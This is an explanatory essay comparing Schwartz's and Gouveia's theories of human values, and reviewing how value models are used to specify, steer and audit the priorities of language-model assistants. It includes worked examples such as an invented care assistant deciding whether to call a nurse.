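In Gouveia's 2003 study, the 252 people in João Pessoa also completed the SVS alongside his questionnaire, and he used multidimensional scaling to plot his six values and Schwartz's ten on one map. Gouveia and colleagues report that Schwartz's values matched the functional theory 100% on the kind of goal and 80% on the kind of need. If these percentages refer to the ten values, two of them did not match the theory on need.

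The perfect match on goals supports both theories, since Schwartz also separates individual, collective and mixed interests. The 80% is harder to interpret. All of Gouveia's values were in the lower half of the map and all of Schwartz's were in the upper half, so one of the map's two dimensions mainly reflected which questionnaire people were answering. That left little room to show a second difference between the values themselves. Hanel and colleagues had a similar problem when they mapped the BVS and the PVQ-RR together. Two dimensions fitted poorly, and the third they added seemed to reflect the format of the questions.

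### Two direct comparisons with opposite results

Hanel and colleagues compared how well different value models predict behaviour. They gave 271 students seven measures, of which only three were usable: the PVQ-RR, the BVS and a task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. The students also reported how good their mental health was and how often they helped others and did things like switching off unused lights.

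The table shows how much of the variation among students each measure explained by itself. The figures are adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors, because 19 scores will explain more than six by chance alone. They come from the 236 students with complete data.

| Outcome | PVQ-RR (19 values) | BVS (six values) | Dividing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | Under 1% |
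| Mental health | 16% | 3% (not significant) | Under 1% |
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Hanel and colleagues also found that adding the PVQ-RR to the BVS improved every prediction, but adding the BVS to the PVQ-RR made no significant difference. In a second analysis, using only the values that correlated with each outcome, suprapersonal values did improve the prediction of helping. Hanel and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-RR is the best predictor of all three outcomes.

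That is a fair conclusion about the questionnaires, but it is little evidence for or against the theories behind them. The regressions entered Schwartz's 19 values as separate predictors and did not use their order around the circle, so the PVQ-RR would have done equally well even if the circle were wrong.

Much of its advantage seems to come from two narrow scales. For each outcome, this table compares the two Schwartz values and the one functional value that correlate with it most strongly, regardless of sign.

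| Outcome | Strongest Schwartz value | Second strongest | Strongest functional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | Universalism–nature, 0.29 | Tradition, 0.23 | Suprapersonal, 0.23 |
| Mental health | Face, 0.27 | Hedonism, 0.16 | Suprapersonal, 0.16 |
| Environmentally friendly behaviour | Universalism–nature, 0.48 | Universalism–concern and universalism–tolerance, 0.22 | Suprapersonal, 0.26 |

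Without the scales for nature and face, the best single value in each model would predict about equally well. Neither scale is in Schwartz's original list of ten values, so the study is better evidence for dividing values finely than for arranging them in a circle.

The 0.48 is also less impressive than it looks, because one portrait on the nature scale describes a person who thinks it important to care for nature, which is close to asking whether someone behaves in an environmentally friendly way. Hanel and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping wording may have helped the PVQ-RR. Gouveia and colleagues go further and count protecting the environment as partly an attitude. If they are right, the nature scale predicts behaviour well because it measures an attitude as well as a value.

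The PVQ-RR also benefited from higher reliability. Dividing a correlation by the square root of a scale's alpha estimates what the correlation would be if the scale had no random error. The nature scale has an alpha of 0.87, so its correlation with environmentally friendly behaviour rises from 0.48 to 0.51. Suprapersonal values have an alpha of only 0.56, so their correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.35. The gap between the two correlations shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16, so random error explains some of the gap but not most of it.

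Nine in ten of the 236 students were women, and all three outcomes were self-reported. Hanel and colleagues write that high scores on the mental health measure mean poor mental health, which implies that students who cared about their public image felt worse, but they discuss the result as if these students had reported feeling better. Either the description of the scoring or the interpretation must be wrong, although the 16% is the same in both cases.

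The contrary result comes from an older work, Lima's master's dissertation *Modelos de valores de Schwartz e Gouveia* (2012), which Gouveia supervised. Lima compared the two models in two Brazilian studies. In the first, 1,173 people completed the BVS and the SVS. Lima found support for the list of values and the general layout in both models, but not for Schwartz's circular order.

In the second study, 836 people answered the BVS, the PVQ-21 and questions about their behaviour. Gouveia's values correlated with behaviour at 0.47 on average and Schwartz's at 0.33. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in a typical behaviour score that each set of values explained, about 22% for Gouveia's and 11% for Schwartz's.

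But Lima tested the two models on different behaviours, using one set to represent Schwartz's values and another to represent Gouveia's. If the second set was closer in wording to the values it represented, the functional theory would have predicted behaviour better for that reason alone. Closer wording in the first set could likewise have favoured Schwartz's theory, so we can't tell from the comparison which model is better.

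The significance test doesn't add much. Lima reports a *t* of −2.59. He probably calculated it by treating the six functional correlations and the ten Schwartz correlations as 16 separate observations, since that gives almost the same figure. If so, having 836 participants only makes each correlation more precise, and the *p*-value should be about 0.02, not less than 0.01 as reported.

The two studies also tested the functional theory against different versions of Schwartz's model. Lima used the short PVQ-21, and Hanel and colleagues used the much longer PVQ-RR. In each study, the better-performing theory had an advantage unrelated to whether values form a circle or express two functions.

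### A test that could separate the theories

To decide between the theories, researchers need a result that one predicts and the other rules out. Most pairs of values can't provide one. For example, excitement and normative values are opposites on Schwartz's circle and share neither a goal nor a need in the functional theory, so both theories predict a low correlation.

The two theories predict different correlations between existence and suprapersonal values. Schwartz's theory predicts a low correlation because their closest counterparts on his circle, security and universalism, are far apart. The functional theory predicts a high correlation because it treats both as central values that are compatible with all the others.

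The circle's prediction can be made more exact. Using the translation table, each functional value gets the position of its counterpart on an evenly spaced circle, or the midpoint if it has two. If *d* is the angle between two values, the circle implies that their correlation is roughly

*r* = *a* + *b* cos *d*,

where *a* allows for people who rate everything high and *b* is the strength of the circular pattern. The Brazilian column below shows the correlations between BVS scores in Gouveia and colleagues' study of students. The Cardiff column is an average of correlations across questionnaires, such as excitement on the BVS with achievement and power on the PVQ-RR.

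| Pair | Angle on the circle | What they share in the functional theory | Brazil | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive and normative | 54° | Social goals | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Excitement and promotion | 72° | Personal goals | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Existence and suprapersonal | 144° | Central goals | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Promotion and interactive | 162° | Nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Excitement and normative | 180° | Nothing | −0.05 | −0.03 |

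The theories agree about four of the pairs, which give estimates for Brazil of about 0.25 for *a* and 0.20 for *b*. The circle then predicts a correlation of 0.25 + 0.20 × cos 144°, or about 0.09, between existence and suprapersonal values. The functional theory predicts a correlation close to 0.34, the average for the other pairs that share a goal. The actual correlation is 0.36.

Uneven spacing can't easily reconcile the circular model with the correlation of 0.36 between existence and suprapersonal values. The two would have to be only about 55° apart, as close as interactive and normative values. The result doesn't depend on using raw scores either. Based on the published correlations and standard deviations, I estimate that centring would reduce the correlation to −0.06, still well above the −0.20 we would expect if the six values had no structure. The two pairs that share nothing would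 fall to −0.33 and −0.51.

This is the best evidence so far for the functional theory over the circle, but it isn't decisive. The Brazilian students answered a questionnaire that Gouveia wrote, and Schwartz could object that health and survival aren't what he means by security. Hanel and colleagues' joint map gives him some support, because existence appeared in the achievement region and suprapersonal values in the stimulation region, and these regions are fairly close together on the circle. The Cardiff figures are less open to this objection, because half of each comparison uses Schwartz's own portraits, but the difference between 0.20 and 0.16 is too small to mean anything in a sample of that size.

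In a fair test, both sides would choose the items and predict the correlations before anyone collected data. All the items should have the same format, so that differences between questionnaires aren't mistaken for differences between values. About 500 people would be enough, because the sampling error of each correlation would be around 0.04. Researchers should also analyse markers such as health and knowledge separately, since Gouveia claims that each is central by itself.

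If security and universalism were as weakly related as the pairs that share nothing, the choice of markers in the BVS would probably explain the high correlation in Brazil. If they were as closely related as pairs that share a goal, Schwartz would have to move them away from the edge of his circle and could no longer treat them as near-opposites when predicting how values relate to attitudes and behaviour.

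## How can a value model be used to specify what an AI system should pursue?

Many developers use Schwartz's list of values, although psychologists have not settled which list is right. There are two main ways to build a system around it. One is to write the values into a program explicitly, with a test for each value and a weight for its importance, so that anyone can trace how the program reached a decision. The other is to start with a language model and steer its answers toward a target value profile.

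### From a word to a test

A program can't check whether an action is fair until somebody decides what counts as fair in that situation. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents each value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram that runs from general ideas to specific ones. The taxonomy is written as V = (N, E, I), where N is the set of ideas, E is the set of links from each idea to the narrower ones beneath it, and I gives each idea a number for its importance. The ideas at the bottom are properties, which are statements a computer can check.

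The main example is uHelp, a phone app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. For a community of single parents in Barcelona, fairness meant balanced give and take, so the property that represents it compares how often a member asks for help with how often they offer it. This didn't make sense for a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. There, fairness meant sharing the work equally among the volunteers. Both communities can use the same taxonomy, with each giving zero importance to any property that doesn't apply to it.

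To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by how well the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while equal workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

This score is hard to interpret because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, and adding a third property with an importance of zero would lower the score from 0.475 to 0.32, even though nothing about the community had changed. Such scores can rank options within one context, but they are a poor way to compare different contexts.

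Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to discuss what a value means and engineers to write the properties. A mistake by the engineers can reverse the value's meaning. For example, the printed formula for give and take requires a member's requests divided by their offers to be greater than 1. That describes someone who asks for more help than they offer, the opposite of Osman and d'Inverno's description in words. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but a program would have followed the formula as printed.

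In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), a shorter version of the work, Osman and d'Inverno describe their approach as aligned with Schwartz's theory, but it does not require his list of values. Instead, the people who will use a system name its values. At the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, they began with four established principles of medical ethics and added others, such as pain control and cost efficiency, after talking with doctors. Three doctors agreed on a ranking of the four principles: justice first, then avoiding harm, patient autonomy, and beneficence, which includes providing benefits and preventing harm.

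### Learning priorities from behaviour

A ranking like the doctors' doesn't show how much of one value is worth giving up for another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a specification needs. A grounding function scores each option on each value. A value system is the order in which a particular person or program ranks the options once the values have different weights.

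Their example is a driver who gives efficiency (a short trip) twice the weight of sustainability (low fuel use).

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the extra time. Under a strict ranking of the two values, the driver would have gone through the city centre.

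The weights can be interpreted only together with the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Suppose we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, so that the sustainability scores halve to −1.0 and −0.6. The totals become −4.6 for the city centre and −4.8 for the highway, so the city centre now scores higher under the same weights. An instruction such as "efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" must therefore also specify the units.

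Instead of asking people for their weights, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer them in two stages. First, experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time and indicate how much better one is than the other. If two options have scores *a* and *b*, the strength of the preference for the first is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

For sustainability, the highway scores −1.2 and the city centre −2.0, which gives a preference strength of 0.69 for the highway, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, finds scores that reproduce the experts' comparisons. In the second stage, an algorithm takes someone's choices and searches for the weights that would make those choices best. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the scores and looks for the best choices.

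They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, artificial firefighters weighed professional caution against saving as many lives as possible. The algorithm recovered their weights almost exactly, finding 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose weights were 0.2 and 0.8. The second simulation used three values and a map of Shanghai's roads, and the weights the algorithm found were sometimes wrong.

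| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's real weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The weights the algorithm found | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights fitted this driver's choices equally well. As a result, the algorithm gave some weight to sustainability, which the driver didn't care about at all. Its weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes.

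It is hard to learn a profile of Schwartz's values from behaviour because one action can serve neighbouring values. If Farida visits her grandmother every Sunday, for example, the visits don't show whether she gives more weight to benevolence or to conformity. A system with the wrong weights for these two values could predict her behaviour well for years and then choose badly the first time they conflicted. Behaviour should reveal priorities between opposite values much more clearly.

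The simulations were also easier than real life. The researchers built the artificial agents to choose by a weighted sum, and the agents all understood each value in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how far the results extend to real data.

### A refused tablet

The following invented example uses three of Schwartz's values to reach a decision. Tomasz is 78 and lives alone with an AI care assistant that reminds him to take his medicine. One evening he refuses his blood pressure tablet because it makes him dizzy. The assistant can either accept his refusal and record it, or call the nurse on duty although he has asked it not to.

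The designer chooses self-direction, security and benevolence as the relevant values. She then writes a test for each one and scores both options from −1 to +1.

| Value | Test | Accept the refusal | Call the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Does Tomasz decide what happens? | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Security | Is he safer as a result? | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Benevolence | Does he get help with the dizziness? | +0.2 | +0.5 |

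She first sets the weights at 0.5 for self-direction, 0.3 for security and 0.2 for benevolence:

- Accept the refusal: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.39
- Call the nurse: 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04

The assistant accepts the refusal. The designer then changes the weights to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

- Accept the refusal: 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.01
- Call the nurse: 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43

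The assistant now calls the nurse, although Tomasz, the tablet and the two options are the same as before. If benevolence keeps its original weight of 0.2, the decision changes once the weight of security exceeds about 0.42.

Schwartz's theory helped with only some of these steps.

| Step | What the designer can rely on |
|---|---|
| Naming the values | Schwartz's list |
| Defining them | Schwartz's definitions, which distinguish, for example, Tomasz's own safety from the stability of society |
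| Expecting a conflict | The circle, where self-direction and security are opposites |
| Writing the tests and scoring the options | Medical knowledge and the facts about Tomasz |
| Setting the weights | A decision by Tomasz, his doctors, the developer or the law |
| Deciding when a rule should override the total | A decision by the same people |

If Tomasz filled in the PVQ-RR questionnaire, his scores would be a poor basis for the weights the designer gives his values. The PVQ-RR measures how important security is to him in general, and someone who likes a safe home may still be willing to risk a missed tablet. Centred scores can also be negative. Farida's score for security was −0.5, and an assistant that used this as a weight would count danger to her as an advantage. The designer could add a constant to make every weight positive, but the size of the constant would affect the decisions,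 and Schwartz's theory gives no basis for choosing it.

The scores also depend on the context. If Tomasz refused a vitamin pill, both security scores would be close to zero, and the assistant would accept his refusal even with the second set of weights, by 0.26 to 0.03.

Setting a threshold for danger is a separate problem. Suppose that missing the dose could kill Tomasz, so the security scores move to the ends of the scale, −1 for accepting his refusal and +1 for calling the nurse. With the first set of weights, accepting still wins, by 0.24 to 0.10, and no greater danger could change the outcome because the scores are already at their limits. The designer could add a rule that the assistant always calls the nurse when a missed dose threatens Tomasz's life, but she would still have to decide how likely death must be before the rule applies. Osman and d'Inverno's properties can be used to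 express such a rule, but not to determine that probability.

The designer should also look for other options, since some actions serve opposite values at once. The assistant could ask Tomasz about the dizziness and offer to ring the pharmacist with him. If this option scored 0.7 on self-direction, 0.3 on security and 0.8 on benevolence, its total would be 0.60 with the first weights and 0.53 with the second. It would beat both original options with either set of weights, so in this case finding a better option matters more than getting the weights right.

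### Moving a language model toward a profile

An assistant that talks with Tomasz will probably run on a language model, and nobody can list and score all of its possible replies in advance. The second approach therefore scores replies after the model has written them. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) presented an early version in *Value FULCRA*. They thought the usual aim of making models "helpful, honest and harmless" was too vague, and proposed describing each reply by its position on Schwartz's ten values.

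Yao and colleagues took 2,500 questions, mostly ones testers had written to provoke harmful answers, with two replies to each. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled every reply on 58 specific values: +1 if the reply supported the value, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if there was no clear connection. The researchers repeated this with five different prompts and took the majority answer. Three people with master's degrees in psychology then corrected the labels on which GPT-4 had been least consistent. Combining the labels for the specific values gave ten numbers for each reply.

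One question was how much a hitman costs. A reply warning that hiring one is illegal and offering help to anyone in danger scored +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. A reply quoting prices scored +1 on achievement, because it completed the task, and −1 on conformity and security.

Yao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller models to score new replies. The best of them, based on Meta's Llama 2, was right 83.2% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely between values. All five models were right more than 93% of the time on hedonism and stimulation. Those values came up less often, so a model could probably do well by choosing "no connection" almost every time. On benevolence, which a care assistant needs, the Llama model was right only 63% of the time.

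The last step is to choose a target and train the language model to give replies closer to that target. Suppose the target is +1 on conformity, security and benevolence and 0 on everything else. The warning about hitmen matches it exactly. The reply with prices differs by 1 each on achievement and benevolence and by 2 each on conformity and security, so its distance from the target is √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4), or about 3.2, and training would favour the warning. The 2023 paper describes this step but doesn't test it.

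Distance in this space ignores the order of the values on Schwartz's circle. If the target is tradition, a reply that expresses conformity is exactly as far away as one that expresses stimulation, even though conformity is close to tradition on the circle and stimulation is opposite it. The method therefore leaves out the order of the values, which is the part of the theory with the best evidence, and keeps the list of ten, although the evidence for that exact number is weak.

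### Targets from surveys

Yao and colleagues suggest that a target could come from experts, from one person's answers to the SVS, or from a country's results in the European Social Survey. A developer could then fine-tune a language model by training it further on texts that express the target values, or on the survey answers themselves. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on texts labelled with Schwartz's values moved models toward a target profile. It also notes that the main drawback of fine-tuning is that it fixes the profile. If Tomasz and his neighbour have different priorities, each of them needs a differently trained model.

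Training on the survey answers is simpler because researchers have already collected them. But a model that has learned to choose "very much like me" for a portrait about safety may have learned only how to fill in the questionnaire. Whether its answers are related to its other behaviour has to be measured.

Another problem is that surveys measure how important benevolence is to people compared with other values, while a developer has to specify how much benevolence each reply should express. Even people who put benevolence first don't want much of it in an answer about train times. Schwartz's theory has no rule for converting a value's importance into the amount a reply should express. National averages also raise the difficulty that Witte and colleagues described in comparing cultures. In a divided country, a model trained on the average may suit hardly anyone.

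### Asking for a value at a chosen strength

Labels of −1, 0 and +1 can't distinguish a reply that mentions safety in passing from one that strongly emphasizes it. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes strength in the target. It defines a model as steerable if a developer can request several values, each at a particular strength, and get a reply that expresses each value at about the requested strength.

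To check this, Kim and colleagues needed to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. The common method is to have a language model rate the text, in this case from −10 to +10. When they gave the same texts to several models, the models disagreed about the direction for 48% of the texts, with some giving a positive score and others a negative one. When models were instead asked which of two texts expresses a value more strongly, disagreement about direction fell to 29%, and the order of the texts matched human labels 84% of the time, up from 77%.

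Kim and colleagues used such comparisons to place about 10,000 texts on a scale for each value. Their formula for pairs of texts is the same one Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for pairs of routes. To score a new reply, Kim and colleagues rank it against texts already on the scale. A third component of VALUEFLOW works out a person's profile from their writing, without a questionnaire. It covers Schwartz's values along with moral foundations, duties and rights.

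Kim and colleagues built each scale separately, so a score of 6 for security isn't necessarily as strong as a score of 6 for self-direction. This matters for decisions like the one about Tomasz, because a developer who wants to trade one value against the other faces the same problem with units as the driver choosing between time and fuel.

In the paper's experiments on ten language models, the effect of steering was asymmetric, so requests of the same size didn't always produce changes of the same size. The paper also reports a "strong-anchor dominance effect", which suggests that one strongly requested value can crowd out the rest of a profile. Steering can also shift values that nobody asked to change.

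Profiles helped models predict how people answer opinion questions. In one of the largest gains, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on questions grouped by religion rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, which still left more than 40% of its predictions wrong.

### When the user pushes back

Most tests of steering stop after one reply, but Tomasz is likely to argue. Liscio and colleagues tested steering over ten turns of conversation, using three language models as assistants and a fourth to play the user. Five of their ten scenarios set self-direction against security, as in the tablet example, and the other five set universalism against power. The assistant and the user favoured the same value in some conversations and opposite values in others.

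They compared four ways of steering the assistant while it runs, without any further training:

- A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to favour one value.
- A system prompt with reminders, which they added whenever another language model judged that the assistant's replies were drifting.
- Activation addition, which changes the numbers inside the model as it writes. The researchers subtract the average internal state for texts about one value from the average for texts about the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's own state.
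- A softer form of activation addition, which makes a smaller change when the model's state already points in the desired direction.

The researchers tracked each conversation with a probe, a simple formula that estimates Schwartz's ten values from a model's internal state. The probe's scores correlated at about 0.65 with the labels on the texts used to evaluate it, so it can show large shifts but not fine differences.

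Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the result usually matched this preference. Steering that seemed to work in the first few replies often faded or reversed later.

Results from the smaller Llama model show how this could affect Tomasz. Liscio and colleagues gave the model a system prompt to favour security while the user argued for self-direction. From the first reply to the last, the balance between the two values moved 1.56 toward self-direction on the probe's standardised scale, compared with 0.33 when neither the model nor the user had instructions. With activation addition, it moved 0.28 toward security. Across the experiment, the effect of activation steering reversed less often, but conversations became incoherent in one of the two steering directions.

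A developer who tested the care assistant with a single message might therefore see it call the nurse, and never discover that it stops calling after Tomasz has objected five times. The developer could avoid this by letting the language model handle the conversation while an explicit rule decides whether to call the nurse, with weights and thresholds that stay the same however long he argues.

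## Can questionnaires and benchmarks measure what a language model values?

Questionnaires and benchmarks can measure how a language model answers under known conditions. They are less reliable for predicting what it will do, and no current method can show by itself that a model has lasting priorities of the kind psychologists call values.

Suppose a health authority is thinking of buying the care assistant that Tomasz uses, and asks an auditor whether the assistant puts patients' safety before their independence. The auditor could give the underlying language model a questionnaire, score its replies to realistic messages, or watch what it does when a patient refuses a tablet.

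Ren, Ye and colleagues used questionnaires from across psychology in *ValueBench* (2024) to test which values models endorse and how well they understand them. Yao and colleagues scored replies on Schwartz's ten values before building *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform they call "generative and self-evolving". In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that most such work gives each model a single profile although its answers vary, and their audit measures that variation.

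### From a survey question to a value profile

Zhang and colleagues asked 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They classed 23 as closed models, which people use through the developer's service, and 83 as open models, which anyone can download. To see how much the answers depend on context, they placed every question in 625 situations. Each situation combines economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community and social rank, with each of these four factors set at one of five levels (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

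One of the survey's questions is how important friends are in the respondent's life. In this example the model's answers are invented, but the scoring follows the study:

1. The researchers write a prompt that describes the situation, gives the question and lists the four possible answers, from "very important" to "not at all important".
2. They estimate how likely the model is to give each answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.
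3. They score the four answers as 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. The model's score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.87.
4. They count this score towards each value that the question is supposed to measure. If two other questions about the same value score 0.45 and 0.55, the average for that value is about 0.62.

The published method for human respondents averages their scores. The formula printed for models adds the scores instead, subtracting those for items where agreement counts against a value, so the researchers presumably rescale the totals before comparing models with people.

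The ten scores make up the model's value profile in one situation. Repeating the process gives 625 profiles, and the researchers treat the variation among them as part of the result. They also scored about 95,000 people who answered the same survey between 2017 and 2022.

Each model answered 242 × 625 = 151,250 queries, which makes about 16 million for all 106. Zhang and colleagues report a total of 31.8 million, about twice as many, and don't explain the difference. They also compared direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning, so they may have run every query both ways.

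### How far are the models from people?

Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between profiles, as Yao and colleagues did between replies and targets. They report an average distance of 0.527 between people. The 12 closed models they list individually are, on average, 0.95 from the human average. (The paper gives 0.98, which seems to leave out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.) The ten open models they list are closer, at 0.75.

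They also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 closed models came closest to the rarest type, the "Dynamic Challenger", whose members make up 10.5% of respondents and score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But six of those nine are versions of OpenAI's GPT, and only three of the other six closed models matched this type, so the result is stronger evidence about OpenAI's models than about closed models in general.

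Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values of their own, concentrated in a narrow region outside the normal human range. The distances are large, but they don't necessarily reflect different priorities, because the scoring includes no centring. Suppose a model has exactly the same priorities as the average person but scores 0.3 higher on every value, because it tends to call everything important. Its distance from the human average would be

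√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95,

the same as the average for the closed models. One of the five human types, the "Quiet Conformist", scores low on all ten values, and these people may similarly be using the lower end of the answer scale, as Ben did in the earlier example. Centring both sets of profiles would show how much of the distance remains.

Whether models fall outside the human range also depends on the comparison. Most models are further from the closest country than the two most distant countries are from each other (0.484). But a country's average doesn't show how far some of its citizens are from it. The average Dynamic Challenger is 0.691 from the human average, further than either of the two Claude models in the study.

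The evidence for narrowness has a similar weakness. For 11 of 21 models, the profiles varied less than those of people in even the most uniform country. But this compares each model's answers in 625 situations with those of many people who each answered once. A single person who took the survey 625 times might also vary less than a whole country.

### Do the answers survive a change of context?

Values are supposed to hold across situations, so an auditor needs to know how much a model's value profile changes with the situation. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about social rank affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed.

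Telling the models to think step by step before answering made a smaller difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest increases were 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement. Reasoning also made the models about 12% less sensitive to context overall, but 13% more sensitive to descriptions of risk. (Zhang and colleagues give the overall drop as 8%, but their figures, 1.58 and 1.39, imply 12%.) Instructing a small Qwen model to express more power had a much larger effect, raising its power score from 0.44 to 0.85. An auditor therefore has to test the care assistant with the instructions it will have in use, because a profile of the language model without them could be a badly inaccurate description of the finished product.

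These shifts may occur because the model's own priorities depend on the situation, or because the model is answering on behalf of the person in the prompt. Each prompt describes somebody's circumstances, and a novelist with stable values would also answer differently for a struggling tenant than for a company director. Researchers could test this by describing the same circumstances as the user's own and telling the model to answer for itself. If the profile still shifted, role-play would be a less likely explanation.

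Zhang and colleagues also claim that models give unstable answers to subjective questions even when the prompt stays the same. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in tweets and ran each query five times with little randomness. More than half of the queries got inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent on mathematical problems. The result is a good reason to repeat every query in an audit, but predicting an emoji doesn't require a judgement about values. The obvious check is to have a model answer a value questionnaire twice, as students did with the PVQ, and to reword the questions the second time.

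### Do questions written for people suit a model?

Zhang and colleagues used five language models to decide which values each survey question measures, and all five assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which concerns the people one is close to, seems a much better match. Stimulation and conformity are also on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so one answer raises the scores for two conflicting values by the same amount.

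Zhang and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake. This mistake could affect the main result, since stimulation was the top value for nine of the 12 closed models. One misplaced question out of 242 can't explain that by itself, but if the coders misplaced many others in the same way, some of the apparent preference for novelty may be warmth towards friends.

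Even a correctly coded question may not mean the same thing to a model as it does to a person. A person who calls friends very important is reporting on their own life, but a language model has no friends. It may instead give the answer most people would approve of. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scales designed for people may miss features of a model's values.

In *Value Portrait* (2025), Han, Choi and colleagues tried to make the questions more suitable by linking realistic interactions with a language model to people's value scores. This approach doesn't depend on a researcher's guess about what an item measures. If people who score high on benevolence identify with a particular reply more than others do, that is evidence that the reply expresses benevolence.

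That evidence is about people, however. Someone who identifies with a gentle reply to a lonely patient probably cares about others in the rest of their life too. But a developer may have trained a model to write gently to every user, and that model might still ignore a patient's interests when it manages his appointments. Realistic items so give better evidence of what a model writes to users, but the auditor still has to check how it acts when it carries out tasks.

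### Do stated values match actions?

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) examine whether language models act in line with their values. A gap wouldn't be unique to models, since value scores explained less than a quarter of the differences in behaviour among Hanel and colleagues' students. But the relationship between people's values and behaviour is known, if modest, and an auditor can't assume that it holds for a model.

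*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the actions of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software. An agent needs a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, returns the results and keeps the task going. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated settings, and every task brings two values into conflict without mentioning either. Psychologists checked each task and its two example solutions, one favouring each value.

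A language model then grades what the agent did. Each value has its own checklist, with items scored 0, 1 or 2 and weighted by importance. Suppose the care assistant has to reorganise a patient's medicines, and the checklist for security has three items with weights of 2, 1 and 1. If the assistant scores 2, 1 and 0 on them, its total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5 out of a possible 8, or 6.25 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 10. If it scores 4 for self-direction, the task counts as a win for security over self-direction. The researchers combine many of these wins and losses into a ranking, with the same kind of formula that other researchers used for pairs of routes and pairs of texts.

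Dong and colleagues tested 14 models with a basic harness and found that their value profiles were broadly similar. Among Schwartz's values, security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49) had the highest average scores. Hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23) had the lowest.

They interpret the similarity as a shared pattern of values, but the tasks could also produce it. On a separate list of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked last or second to last for 13 of the 14 models and third to last for the other. Perhaps all the models place little value on privacy, or perhaps the privacy tasks offer fewer chances to protect privacy than the family tasks offer to show loyalty. Giving people the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If people also scored low on privacy, the tasks would be the likelier cause.

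#### The same model in a different harness

Dong and colleagues then ran three of the models in three other harnesses. For 74% of the 93 values they compared within a model, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 1 point, and for 26% they differed by more than 2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh among Schwartz's ten values with the basic harness and second with OpenClaw, a widely used open-source harness. OpenClaw raised the conformity score by 2.62 points for Sonnet 4.6 but by only 0.58 for Kimi K2.5, so an auditor can't measure a harness's effect on one model and apply the result to every other.

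Dong and colleagues argue that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model. However, they compare gaps between harnesses on individual values with gaps between models on averages over many values. The model gaps are only 0.33 to 1.25 points, but averaging cancels out highs and lows. Their results for the 14 everyday values allow a fairer comparison, because they show the gap between the highest and lowest model on each value. It ranges from 1.6 to 4.5 points and averages 2.4. Some of that gap arises because 14 models have more room to differ than four harnesses do. The choice of harness clearly matters, but these figures suggest that the choice of model matters more.

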